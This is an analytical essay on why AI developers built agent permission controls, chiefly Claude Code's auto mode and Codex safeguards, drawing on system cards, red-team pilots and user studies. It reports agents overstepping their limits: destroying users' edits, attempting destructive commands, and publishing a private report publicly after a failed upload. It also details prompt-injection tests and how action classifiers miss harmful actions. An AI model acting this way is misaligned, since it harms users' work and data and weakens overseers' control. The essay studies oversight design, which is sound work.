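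Anthropic's policy lists three changes for version 3.1, but its website lists only two, omitting the one about staff feedback. In the same website entry, Anthropic promised to log future changes in both places.

A company can also give different reasons for a revision in its policy and on its website. In 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between major tests from three months to six. It explained in the policy that the shorter interval had made teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones. It mentioned only on its website that it had finished its latest tests three days late.

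The changelog entry for version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy is one of the shortest, although it covers the biggest change. It describes a "comprehensive rewrite" and links to a separate explanation. It doesn't mention that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, which was the main point of Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic discussed this openly in the policy's introduction, so readers who went beyond the changelog could find it.

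OpenAI faced a more serious complaint about its April 2025 revision. The company had added categories for models that might copy themselves or conceal their abilities, and stopped testing specifically for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that the revision divided safety experts. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, claimed that the company had also stopped requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models (models given extra training for a particular purpose) and had left this out of its list of changes. A researcher can check this claim by looking for the requirement in the earlier beta text, the revision, and the company's list.

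Even a complete entry on a revision can leave its cause unclear. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed ASL-3, its standard for protecting more dangerous models, to exclude theft by "sophisticated insiders". Eight days later, it announced ASL-3 protections with the release of Claude Opus 4. A critic argued that the exemption might cover a large share of technical staff and that the timing suggested Anthropic hadn't met the original standard, but accepted that temporary measures might have kept the company compliant. Another commentator thought a company could reasonably lower a requirement late, once it understood the risk better.

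Anthropic called the revision minor on its website and gave its reasons in the changelog. It expected weapons misuse to come mainly from many users bypassing a model's safeguards, and it thought few employees would be capable of stealing a model. For automated research, it was more worried about sabotage by the AI itself. These reasons explain why Anthropic considered the weaker standard sufficient, but not why it made the change that week. Even if the reasons were sincere, a deadline may have been the immediate cause.

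Outside trackers help with some of these problems. METR's index lists versions but dates them only by month, so versions 3.1 and 3.2 both appear under April 2026. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks changes and alleged violations on its Watchtower site. The entries include the group's own judgements, so they are useful for finding disputed passages but don't replace comparing the texts.

### Legal duties to explain a change

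Since January 1, 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If they make a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Gallagher notes that the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to record how and why they changed a safety framework, but that explanation may reach only the AI Office. The duties that the Code helps companies meet began to apply on August 2, 2025.

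Anthropic's changelog gives many reasons, but it presents none of them as a justification under SB 53. The company handles that law in separate documents, including a Frontier Compliance Framework that it published shortly before the law took effect. Gallagher criticises this framework as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards. Anthropic says it wants the policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it considers most important rather than cover every legal obligation. California's duty to give reasons therefore applies to changes in the compliance document, while the more detailed policy remains voluntary. Neither covers a change to a permission setting unless the company has made that setting part of its framework.

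## Was the control built against misuse rather than the model's own conduct?

A company can add a control to prevent people from misusing its agent rather than to correct the agent's own behaviour. Anthropic reports on malicious users, prompt injection and overeager behaviour in the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, and describes safeguards against all three. One control can address several of these concerns, so a finding of overeager behaviour isn't enough to show which concern led to the control.

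Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 for misuse by giving it 49 malicious prompts in Claude Code, ten times each. The model refused 83.2% of the time without mitigations. This rose to 99.6% with added instructions in the system prompt (the standing text that a product gives its model) and a reminder to consider whether a file is malicious, shown when the model reads one. Anthropic said it would apply both measures to Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, as it had for previous models. Its separate changes to Claude Code against overeager behaviour probably also involved prompting. If a diff of the system prompt from early February showed new cautionary instructions, they could have come from either effort.

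The injection results are more useful evidence. Gray Swan, an outside security company, supplied an automated attacker that adapts to the model it faces. In coding tasks, it never succeeded against Opus 4.6, even with 200 attempts per goal and no extra safeguards. In graphical computer use, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without safeguards and 9.7% with them. Anthropic therefore had little new reason from the card to protect a coding tool from injection, whereas staff had seen overeager behaviour in coding. This is slight evidence that overeagerness was a reason for auto mode. It is only slight because attackers improve, and because auto mode also launched with Sonnet 4.6, which the card's injection results don't cover.

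### Four reasons for a dangerous action

In its engineering post on auto mode, Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: overeager behaviour, honest mistakes, prompt injection and misalignment. In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges what an action will affect, for example by assuming a shared resource is a test copy. Anthropic writes that it doesn't currently see misalignment in practice, though it tests every model for it.

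Malicious users aren't on the list. A classifier that compares actions with the user's wishes does little to stop a user who wants to cause harm, so misuse by users is a poor explanation for auto mode. Prompt injection is a much better explanation, because the wrongdoer is a third party and the user is a victim.

Anthropic writes, "In all four cases, the defense is to block the action." This lets engineers stop an upload of private files without knowing why the agent attempted it, but it also means a researcher can't infer the motive for a control from what it blocks.

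### Separating the purposes by component

Some parts of auto mode would be useless against one of the four threats, so a researcher can ask which concern would have led an engineer to add each part.

The clearest case of a control built against misuse is a probe that scans web pages, files and command output before the agent reads them, and adds a warning if the content looks hostile. An agent can be overeager without encountering hostile content, so only the threat of prompt injection gives a reason to expect this probe. But the Opus 4.6 card had said that similar classifiers were on by default in many of Anthropic's agentic products. The probe may therefore be older than auto mode, so its purpose can't explain why Anthropic built the rest of auto mode.

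Checking each action against what the user authorised is a more natural response to overeagerness. It also helps against injection, because the user won't have asked for what the attacker wants.

A design choice that weakens protection against one threat to strengthen it against another can show which threat mattered more to the developer. Anthropic calls hiding tool output from the classifier its primary injection defence at that stage. As a result, if an agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job or invented it. The hidden output would help catch honest mistakes, but Anthropic writes that it accepts this loss to make the classifier more robust against injection. However, hiding the output along with the agent's own messages also improved results on the overeager test set, which makes the choice weaker evidence of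 Anthropic's priorities.

Anthropic runs the same classifier twice when an agent delegates work to a subagent, for two different reasons. The subagent treats the main agent's instruction as a user request, so an idea the user never approved could look authorised. The first check, at delegation, catches this overreach by the main agent. The second, when the subagent returns its results, is there in case hostile content compromised the subagent while it worked.

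| Observation | Explanation it favours | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| the product screens what the agent reads | prompt injection | the screen may predate the control |
| the classifier checks actions against the user's authorisation | overeager behaviour or honest mistakes | this also stops many hijacked agents |
| the classifier can't see tool output | prompt injection | this also helped on overeager cases |
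| the classifier can't see the agent's explanations | the model's own conduct | a hijacked agent might also offer a persuasive excuse |
| the classifier checks work before delegation | overeager behaviour | a hijacked main agent could also delegate |
| the classifier checks a subagent's work on its return | prompt injection | the subagent may have overstepped by itself |
| the company verifies identities or bans accounts | malicious users | auto mode has no such component |

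### Later changes to auto mode

Anthropic changed auto mode repeatedly after March, and its reasons for those changes are a further test of what the control was for.

The evidence is best for the changes that followed Apollo Research's pilot. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (July 13, 2026) describes the pilot's "attacks" as failures of different severity, so they weren't necessarily instructions planted by an outsider. Anthropic calls the attacks more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The pilot therefore mainly tested whether auto mode could stop a badly behaved agent, whatever the cause.

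The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across two sets of attacks combined, one that Anthropic had seen and one that it never received. On the second set, the revised classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. If the miss rate on that set also started at 12%, these figures imply a new rate of about 8%. The improvement therefore doesn't seem to depend on tuning the classifier to particular attacks.

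Anthropic says it achieved this mainly by giving the classifier information about whether a repository was public, what state its files were in, and how to handle different kinds of data. Apollo had reported earlier that Anthropic implemented its recommendations. The version notes in Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* fit both accounts. From version 2.1.200, the classifier could consider evidence in the session that a repository was public. From version 2.1.203, it could accept a private repository as a destination for confidential material but not for secrets. Both versions were out by July 17. The claim that the pilot influenced auto mode reaches grade 4 on the five-grade scale, higher than any claim about the Opus 4.6 card, because the link is stated and Apollo gives a separate account. However, Apollo has an interest in the result, since it is inviting other developers to commission similar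 tests. Neither company states who paid for the pilot.

Before a command that could discard unsaved work in a repository, the classifier now receives information about which changes the user would lose. Anthropic lists information about the state of the repository among its responses to Apollo's attacks, so the stated cause is the pilot. Without that statement, it would have been easy to attribute the addition to the February incident in which Opus 4.6 destroyed a user's changes, which it closely matches. That incident may also have contributed.

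Anthropic also introduced hard rules, which the classifier can never override, whatever the user says. The only built-in hard rule covers data exfiltration. Soft rules cover actions such as production deployments, which the classifier allows if the user specifically asks for them. The original engineering post does not describe hard rules, but by August 7 Anthropic had listed them among recent additions.

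If overeagerness were the only concern, a hard rule wouldn't be an obvious choice, because clear permission from the user should settle whether the agent has overstepped. Prompt injection explains the rule better, since attackers often try to steal private data. But the classifier's most common error on overeager actions was to infer consent that the user hadn't given, and a rule that ignores consent avoids that error. An agent can also leak data without an attacker. In one internal case, an upload to a company drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Anthropic also says that administrators can write hard rules that apply even when their own users request an action, so control over employees is another possible purpose. Anthropic doesn't say which of these concerns came first.

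The third piece of evidence is a test that Anthropic commissioned, and presumably paid for, from Trajectory Labs. It covered only prompt injection. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, for 720 attempts per model, and withheld the scenarios from Anthropic. No attempt succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 42 (5.83%) succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex with Auto-review.

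Those figures are weak evidence of what auto mode contributed, because most of the resistance came from the models. With permission checks switched off, attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. If each of the three models faced the full set, auto mode could have prevented only about two successful attacks in 2,160 attempts.

Anthropic also sells one of the two products compared. It discloses that Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection, without the protections built into either company's browser extension, and that OpenAI had since updated Auto-review. The test used the versions available on July 17, when auto mode was almost four months old, so it could have influenced the August decision to make auto mode the default but not the decision to build it.

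### The cyber classification of GPT-5.3-Codex

Misuse plainly explains some of Codex's controls. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026, the day Anthropic published the Opus 4.6 card, and treated it as High in cybersecurity, meaning that it removes existing bottlenecks to carrying out cyber operations at scale. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company had no definitive evidence that the model was this capable. OpenAI couldn't rule it out, however, because the model was the first to pass the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber tests.

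Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company can't release a model rated High without first putting safeguards in place, as Fortune (2026) reported. The classification is therefore enough to explain a restriction that shipped with GPT-5.3-Codex, even if the model had never overstepped a user's instructions. OpenAI's stated reasons show which safeguards this applies to:

| Safeguard | OpenAI's stated reason | Could the classification have caused it? |
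|---|---|---|
| sandbox with no network access by default | prompt injection, data leaks and accidental connections to malicious sites | no, it is older |
| file edits limited to the current project | unauthorised changes and unintended consequences | no, this is part of the older sandbox |
| training and instructions against destroying data | Codex models were more likely to attempt this after meeting a user's edits | unlikely, since OpenAI names a different cause |
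| monitor for cyber content | detecting high-risk cyber use | yes |
| account enforcement and identity checks | stopping threat actors while keeping access for defenders | yes |

The High cybersecurity classification cannot have been the original cause of the sandbox, because OpenAI had already described the sandbox in system cards for two earlier models it rated below High. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), dated November 18, has sections on the sandbox and network access, and the GPT-5.2-Codex card lists both controls again. The classification could still have led OpenAI to adjust the sandbox in February.

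In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, the clearest stated link between model behaviour and a control concerns destructive actions. OpenAI had observed that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered the user's edits. It trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving them alone. It also added instructions to the Codex command-line tool so that the model would ask the user about conflicts before continuing, and built an evaluation to measure whether the changes worked. The link between the observation and the added instructions is grade 3. A dated commit containing those instructions could raise it to grade 4.

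The cyber monitor also inspects the agent's tool calls, but it looks for content that could help with a serious cyber operation, not for actions the user didn't authorise. If an agent destroyed its user's work, the monitor would probably not flag it.

The monitor's error rates also suggest that it had a different purpose from auto mode. On deliberately difficult examples, it caught 88.8% of risky model responses, but only 24.1% of the responses it flagged were risky. OpenAI wrote that it accepted false alarms to catch more dangerous interactions. Anthropic made nearly the opposite choice with auto mode's second stage, which lets more dangerous actions through to avoid interrupting harmless ones. The two test sets aren't comparable, so the results show only which kind of error each company was more willing to accept.

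Even the cyber safeguards were in development before this model was classified. OpenAI describes them as the result of months of work, and outside testers were attacking the monitor in December 2025, using an earlier model. OpenAI probably expected some model to reach High soon and prepared for it. If so, the February result explains when the safeguards became mandatory, but not why OpenAI started working on them.

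OpenAI acknowledges that its cybersecurity preparations had "focused primarily on misuse risks". The monitoring it describes for misaligned behaviour covers agents used inside the company, reviews their actions only afterwards, and doesn't include customers' permission settings.

### One component with several purposes

Developers sometimes document a single reason for a control. Claude Code asks for confirmation before deleting a user's home directory even in the mode that skips almost all other prompts, and Anthropic describes this prompt as "a circuit breaker against model error". That wording is evidence that the prompt concerns the model's own conduct, but not that any particular finding led to it.

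The Codex network setting is harder to interpret because it has no separate parts to compare. OpenAI names injection, data leaks and accidental connections together as reasons for turning network access off by default, and all three predict that default. If each reason would have been enough on its own, the default didn't depend on any one of them, even though all three were real reasons.

Auto mode's action check presents the same difficulty. Anthropic tuned it to catch overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, but hasn't said whether either of those, or prompt injection, would have been enough reason on its own to build the check. An early proposal that ranked the threats could settle this, as could a prototype tested against only one of them. Without such a record, a researcher can report the purposes Anthropic gives for the check, but not which of them was necessary.

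## Was the control built to make the product easier to use?

Permission prompts interrupt people who want to leave an agent working, and approval fatigue makes the prompts an unreliable safeguard. When Anthropic launched auto mode, it emphasized the interruptions, saying that users couldn't "kick off a large task and walk away". Its engineering post began with approval fatigue. Either problem could have led Anthropic to build auto mode without any finding from the Opus 4.6 system card.

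### How closely people read prompts

Anthropic's reported acceptance rate rose from 93% in the engineering post to 97% in August. Anthropic doesn't say which dates or users either figure covers. Growing fatigue or better-behaved models could explain the rise. Anthropic also reported in August that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them before it started work, and took this as a sign that people examine plans more closely than single commands. That is plausible, though a user can reject a plan because they want a different design rather than because it looks dangerous.

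Many users had found ways to avoid prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed them or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules were very broad, such as approving every Python command, which is nearly the same as approving everything. Anthropic reports that 48% had such broad rules, but it is unclear whether that means 48% of all active users or of those who had written a rule, which would be about 24% of users.

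The June figures are too late to explain why Anthropic built a feature it launched in March. The company may have had similar data earlier, but the 93% figure is the only one it published near the launch.

Independent research supports the general picture. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven kinds of agent action without close review. The share was almost as high among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code (61%) as among the others (67%). But it was much lower for any single kind of action, ranging from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the true rates could be higher or lower.

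In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. Prompts can also be hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of these and uninformative prompts to 31, with some overlap. For instance, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

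### The study of 1,053 testers

To justify the new default in August, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They worked with the agent in a test environment, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval had no effect because only the text of the prompt had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

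Anthropic published the totals and the number of cases where only one reviewer caught the command. The remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

If the classifier and a human had both reviewed every command in this setting, and either could stop it, they would have caught 943, only six more than the classifier alone.

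Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this decline, but fatigue that built up during the session can't explain why testers missed about five in six dangerous commands near the start. They may have arrived with the habit of approving, cared little about a test environment, or failed to understand the commands. The decline could also have occurred because people who approve quickly get through more prompts, which would leave more careless testers in the late group. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous commands at random.

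The study has other limits:

- **Setting:** Nothing the testers owned was at risk. A developer working on a company's live database might read more carefully.
- **Independence:** Anthropic commissioned the study, sells the product and published the result in the post announcing the new default.
- **Type of command:** All the substituted commands were meant to be clearly dangerous. Overeager actions often look like sensible next steps, and the March version of the classifier missed 17% of real ones.
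- **False alarms:** Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused in these sessions. A reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%.

It's also unclear how much the testers knew about software. The post calls them "professional testers", but its chart's caption, as transcribed by Willison (2026), calls them developers. Willison accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't keep them safe, but pointed out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands.

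People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant that handled email, travel and purchases. It proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven on average.

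The difference from 13.6% probably has several causes. Yan described each action in plain language, the session was short, and more than a third of the actions were overreach. Anthropic's testers faced one dangerous command among many technical prompts. Anthropic's result is therefore evidence about rare dangers in long sessions, not about human review in general.

Yan's results also give little support for the idea that people pay more attention when they see fewer prompts. For a second group, a model approved eight harmless actions and passed on the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach. Participants blocked 53.9% of those cases, no better than the first group, who saw all 18 actions. But the first group spent less than two and a half minutes on their decisions, so fatigue had little time to develop.

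### What each motive predicts about the design

A control built only because agents overstep should restrict them more. One built only to reduce approval fatigue should show fewer prompts, which Anthropic could have achieved by approving more commands automatically. A control built for both reasons should stop asking about routine actions but still block dangerous ones. Auto mode does this, but so would a control built to reduce both fatigue and prompt injection.

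The parts of auto mode pull in both directions:

| Part of auto mode | Effect on oversight |
|---|---|
| sets aside users' broad approval rules | tightens |
| checks changes to protected files even if a user's rule allows them | tightens |
| lets a classifier decide on shell commands | tightens for people who bypassed checks, loosens for people who read prompts |
| allows edits inside the project without asking | loosens for people who approved each edit |
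| reviews blocked actions again to remove false alarms | loosens |
| tells a blocked agent to try another approach before involving the user | loosens |
| encourages the agent to continue without clarifying questions | loosens |

The best evidence of a safety motive is that auto mode suspends broad rules that already spared users from prompts. A company concerned only with convenience would have left those rules in place. Anthropic explains that doing so would have kept the classifier from seeing the most dangerous commands. The rules return when the user leaves auto mode.

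Overeager behaviour is a poor explanation for why auto mode discourages clarifying questions. The wish for long, uninterrupted sessions is a much better one. In the Opus 4.6 card, instructions to check with the user when uncertain had improved the model's safety scores in coding, whereas auto mode discourages such checks. Discouraging questions also conflicts with what many developers want, since 57% of those surveyed by Wu and colleagues wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous. However, the guidance against asking questions appears in Anthropic's later documentation and may not have been part of auto mode at launch.

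The classifier's second stage also makes the product more convenient, because it reduces false alarms, though it results in more misses. But it could have had a safety purpose too, because users might have gone back to bypassing permissions if the check had often blocked harmless work.

Auto mode also avoids more interruptions than it would need to if the only problem were that users don't read prompts. In that case, Anthropic could have asked users about only the risky actions. Instead, the classifier usually blocks those actions and the agent looks for another way. One possible safety reason is that users might approve the risky actions anyway, as Yan's second group did 46% of the time.

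A different change to Claude Code was purely restrictive. According to Anthropic's *Week 23 · June 1–5, 2026* (2026), Claude Code began asking permission before writing files that can run code, such as shell startup files, even in a mode that otherwise approves edits automatically. This made the product slightly less convenient, so ease of use can't explain the change. Anthropic didn't cite a finding as the reason for it.

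### The order of the rollout

Anthropic's release summaries and announcements give most of the dates. Its *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026) records when auto mode reached the Pro plan, and its *What's new* lists the main changes from March to June.

| Date (2026) | Availability of auto mode |
|---|---|
| March 24 | research preview on the Team plan, with Enterprise and API access due within days |
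| May 18–22 | Pro plan |
| June 1–5 | available on request through three cloud providers |
| July 10 | generally available |
| August 14 | default for new Claude Code sessions on Pro, Max and Team |
| week of October 26 | default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same plans |

Customers could already turn on auto mode on the cloud providers in June with a special setting. The July 10 release, which *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.207* (Ishikawa, 2026) describes as opening auto mode on those providers, apparently removed the need for that setting. Anthropic later made auto mode the default in version 2.1.283, in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code, for every plan and provider except in organisations that use its configuration for US health-privacy rules.

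A concern for safety could explain either a fast release, to reach people who had turned off all checks, or a slow one, to make sure the classifier worked. Pro users waited about eight weeks, which fits caution better than urgency.

Cost leads to a clearer prediction. Every check uses computing power, and API customers pay for their usage while subscribers pay a fixed fee. A company trying to limit its own costs would offer auto mode to API customers early and to individual subscribers late, which matches the spring rollout. The August change doesn't fit, because Anthropic made auto mode the default for subscribers first and stopped charging them for the checks.

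The order in which the feature was released gives little support to a sales motive, because that motive could explain almost any order. A company seeking sales would have reason to start with businesses, which buy many accounts and often have rules against bypassing permissions. It would also have reason to delay the release to Enterprise customers, since administrators dislike surprises. A sales motive would also explain a free check and a default that lets everyone try the feature.

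The default change gives better evidence about whom Anthropic was trying to reach. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was meant for people who skipped permissions and for tasks where careful approval wasn't worth the effort. But the August default moved people who had never chosen a mode and would otherwise have received prompts. It didn't automatically move people who had chosen to bypass permissions. At most, they saw a message asking whether they wanted to switch. For the people who were moved, auto mode removes human approvals, so Anthropic had to show that the classifier was better than a person reading prompts, which is the comparison the tester study addressed.

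Anthropic also supported the change with data from real use. From May to June, it examined sessions that its safety systems flagged and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This suggests that auto mode did no worse than prompts, but users chose their own modes and may have been doing different work in each. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurred overall. If the safety systems flagged more minor problems in auto mode, its percentage would fall even if the number of serious incidents stayed the same.

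### What Anthropic had to gain

Anthropic was open about the commercial benefits in August. It said auto mode made models such as Claude Opus 5 more practical for tasks that take hours, and that auto mode users on business plans shipped about 25% more pull requests. The 25% figure is hard to interpret because early adopters may already produce more, and because a pull request can be small or other developers may reject it.

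*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories on Anthropic's site, adds that Claude worked nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Removing prompts almost guarantees a result like this, so it shows that auto mode did what users wanted but not that they finished more work. Longer sessions also give Anthropic a reason to promote the feature, because customers who leave agents running for hours probably use more of its service.

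Anthropic's decision to stop charging for the checks is consistent with both a safety motive and a sales motive. Bypassing permissions has no such charge, so a fee for the safer option would have encouraged some people to choose the riskier one. A fee would also have caused complaints once the check was on by default. Anthropic planned to extend the change to Enterprise, API and cloud customers within about a month. According to Anthropic's later documentation, separate classifier calls still count towards those customers' usage, but many sessions no longer need them because its servers run the check as part of the main request.

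Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, hated approval prompts, but the company considered it too dangerous to turn them off, according to a story in Vorwerck's collection. Before auto mode launched, an engineer there had started building a substitute. It sent each action to a small model, which approved about 90% automatically and passed sensitive ones to a person.

Nuro had no access to Anthropic's internal incident log, yet its engineer arrived at a similar control. This makes it more likely that Anthropic would have built something like auto mode without the Opus 4.6 findings. But this is only one case, which Anthropic chose to publish, and the engineer may have known about agents' mistakes from his own work or from the system card. The two controls also share only the general idea, so the similarity doesn't weaken the evidence that Anthropic's observations influenced the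 classifier's detailed rules.

### Are usability and safety rival explanations?

Ease of use and safety are rival explanations only if Anthropic could have had one motive without the other. It could have wanted to reduce interruptions for ease of use alone. A prompt that stops a task overnight is annoying even if the user reads it carefully, and removing it makes the product easier to use but no safer. Prompts that users don't read are also a nuisance, but they fail to protect the user as well, so replacing them with a working check improves both usability and safety.

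*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) presents most approval systems as a trade-off between user fatigue and security. The exception is screening that adapts to the risk of each action, which is claimed to reduce fatigue and improve security. The paper describes this approach as existing only in academic research as of May 2026, although auto mode, released two months earlier, looks like an example.

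Still, the safety argument for removing prompts is incomplete, because Anthropic could have tried to make people read them, for example by describing a command's effects in plain language. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four sensitive kinds of action without close review, which suggests that people check more when they have something concrete to look at. Fatigue alone doesn't explain why Anthropic replaced the human reader instead of improving the prompt, but the desire for longer sessions does, as does the belief that better prompts wouldn't work.

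### Evidence that could divide the credit

Anthropic gave problems with prompts as its reason for building auto mode, so the claim that those problems influenced the decision to build it gets grade 3 on the five-grade scale. The claim that the Opus 4.6 findings influenced that decision gets only grade 1. The difference in grades doesn't show that prompts mattered more, since a company may prefer to advertise convenience rather than its agents' mistakes.

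If Anthropic would not have built auto mode with only one of the two motives, dividing the credit 60/40 between them makes no sense. It's more useful to ask which motive each part of auto mode depended on, and some records could help answer that.

The most direct evidence would be the targets Anthropic set before the launch. A limit on false alarms would suggest the control was built for usability, while a limit on missed overeager actions would suggest it was built in response to the system-card findings. If the team set both, how it resolved conflicts between them would show which had priority. Drafts of the second classifier stage would be especially useful because that stage reduces interruptions at the expense of some safety.

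Regular figures on the share of sessions that bypassed permissions would show whether auto mode mainly replaced human review or no checks at all. Anthropic has published only one figure, 25%, and a single figure can't show a change. An internal target for reducing that share would be good evidence of a safety motive. If tests showed that people still approved dangerous commands when given clearer prompts, safety could explain why Anthropic removed the human from most decisions. If Anthropic never tried clearer prompts, convenience is the more likely explanation for that choice.

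## What if the decision was never documented?

Anthropic may have kept internal targets and drafts that would explain why it built auto mode, or its engineers may have made the decision in a conversation that nobody wrote down. Either way, an outside researcher finds no record and has to judge how much its absence counts against a causal claim.

A missing record weakens a claim only if the record would probably exist were the claim true, and the researcher would probably have found it. Let *s* be the probability of finding the record if the claim is true, and *f* the probability of finding it if the claim is false. The likelihood ratio for an empty search is then:

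**(1 − *s*) / (1 − *f*)**

Here are two invented cases. Both start from a probability of 0.30 that an incident led a company to build a control.

| | Release notes that rarely give reasons | Public reviews of every data-loss incident |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding a mention if the claim is true (*s*) | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| Chance of finding one if it is false (*f*) | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Likelihood ratio if nothing turns up | 0.98 | 0.11 |
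| Probability afterwards | 0.296 | 0.043 |

The release notes would almost never mention the incident, so finding no mention there barely changes the probability. The reviews are more informative because this company publishes one whenever its agent destroys customer data. If such an incident had led to the control, a review should exist. The 0.05 allows for an incident that happened but didn't influence the control.

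A poor search makes the missing review less informative. If the researcher could find only half of the company's reviews, *s* would fall to 0.45 and *f* to 0.025, and the probability would drop only to 0.19. So it helps to report which pages and dates a search covered.

### Behaviour that changes without a new version

Claude Code turns some features on through feature flags, which are settings it fetches from Anthropic's servers. Anthropic's *Environment variables* lists starting sessions in auto mode by default on the Pro, Max and Team plans as one of the features that depend on these flags. Claude Code doesn't fetch them if the user has turned off usage reporting, and it normally doesn't if it runs through an outside cloud provider. Even with the same version on the same laptop, the first session after an upgrade can start in Manual mode, where the user approves most actions, while the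 next one that day starts in auto mode.

That page may be partly out of date, because auto mode is now the default on every plan.

Anthropic can also turn auto mode off from its servers, and a session that receives this signal keeps auto mode off until the session ends. For direct connections to Anthropic, the company has been gradually moving the check on each action to its servers, and the results determine what the agent may do. A researcher who saved the rules printed by every version of Claude Code could therefore miss a change to the rules applied on the server.

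Server-side settings mainly make the order of events harder to establish. Suppose a company adds a check to its package in February, observes a problem in March and switches the check on in April. Going by the package, the check came before the finding. That is the right order for judging whether the finding led the company to build the check, but it is misleading for judging whether the finding determined when users received it.

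When a company rolls out a control gradually, failing to find it is weaker evidence that it doesn't exist. If 5% of accounts have the control, there is an 86% chance that none of a researcher's three randomly chosen accounts has it. Researchers can explain some differences between users by recording each account's plan, provider and settings, but not differences caused by random assignment.

Companies sometimes give a general warning instead of announcing each change. OpenAI says in its model release notes that it will keep adjusting how long its models think "as models evolve". Users know to expect changes, but they can't tell from the warning when any particular change was made.

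### When users noticed first

In April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that users of Claude Code had noticed real changes before the company explained them. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints, which InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes as lasting six weeks, to three causes:

| Date | What Anthropic changed | What happened next |
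|---|---|---|
| March 4 | lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | Anthropic reversed the change on April 7 |
| March 26 | cleared old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug repeated this on every later turn | Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10 |
| April 16 | added a system prompt instruction to keep responses short | Anthropic removed it on April 20 |

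Anthropic explained the March 4 change in a dialog inside the product. It describes no similar notice for the other two, so they are better examples of undocumented changes. Willison (2026) concluded from Anthropic's account that the complaints were "grounded in real problems".

The April 16 instruction limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and usually to 100 in its final response. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks without finding a problem. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in performance on one test. Anthropic removed the instruction in a numbered release, which suggests it was part of the package. If so, comparing versions could have revealed the wording immediately, but not its effect on code quality.

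Some changes in behaviour were never decided on, so no document can give a motive for them. The March 26 bug is an example. Anthropic had decided to clear old reasoning once, to make an idle session quicker to resume, but the bug cleared it repeatedly, and users described the agent as forgetful.

Outsiders can also detect a real change and blame the wrong cause. Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chip company AMD, analysed Claude Code's behaviour and found that it had become worse at complex tasks. TechRadar reports that she saw a strong correlation between the decline and a new setting that hid the model's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on the forum Hacker News as bcherny that the setting affected only the display. The setting wasn't among the three causes that Anthropic later identified, which fits his reply, although both explanations come from the same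 company.

Anthropic's engineers, who could see the code and the servers, needed more than a week to find the cause of the March 26 problem. An unrelated server experiment and a change to how the product displayed reasoning had made the problem harder to reproduce. An outsider who relies on dates alone will find it even harder to separate overlapping changes.

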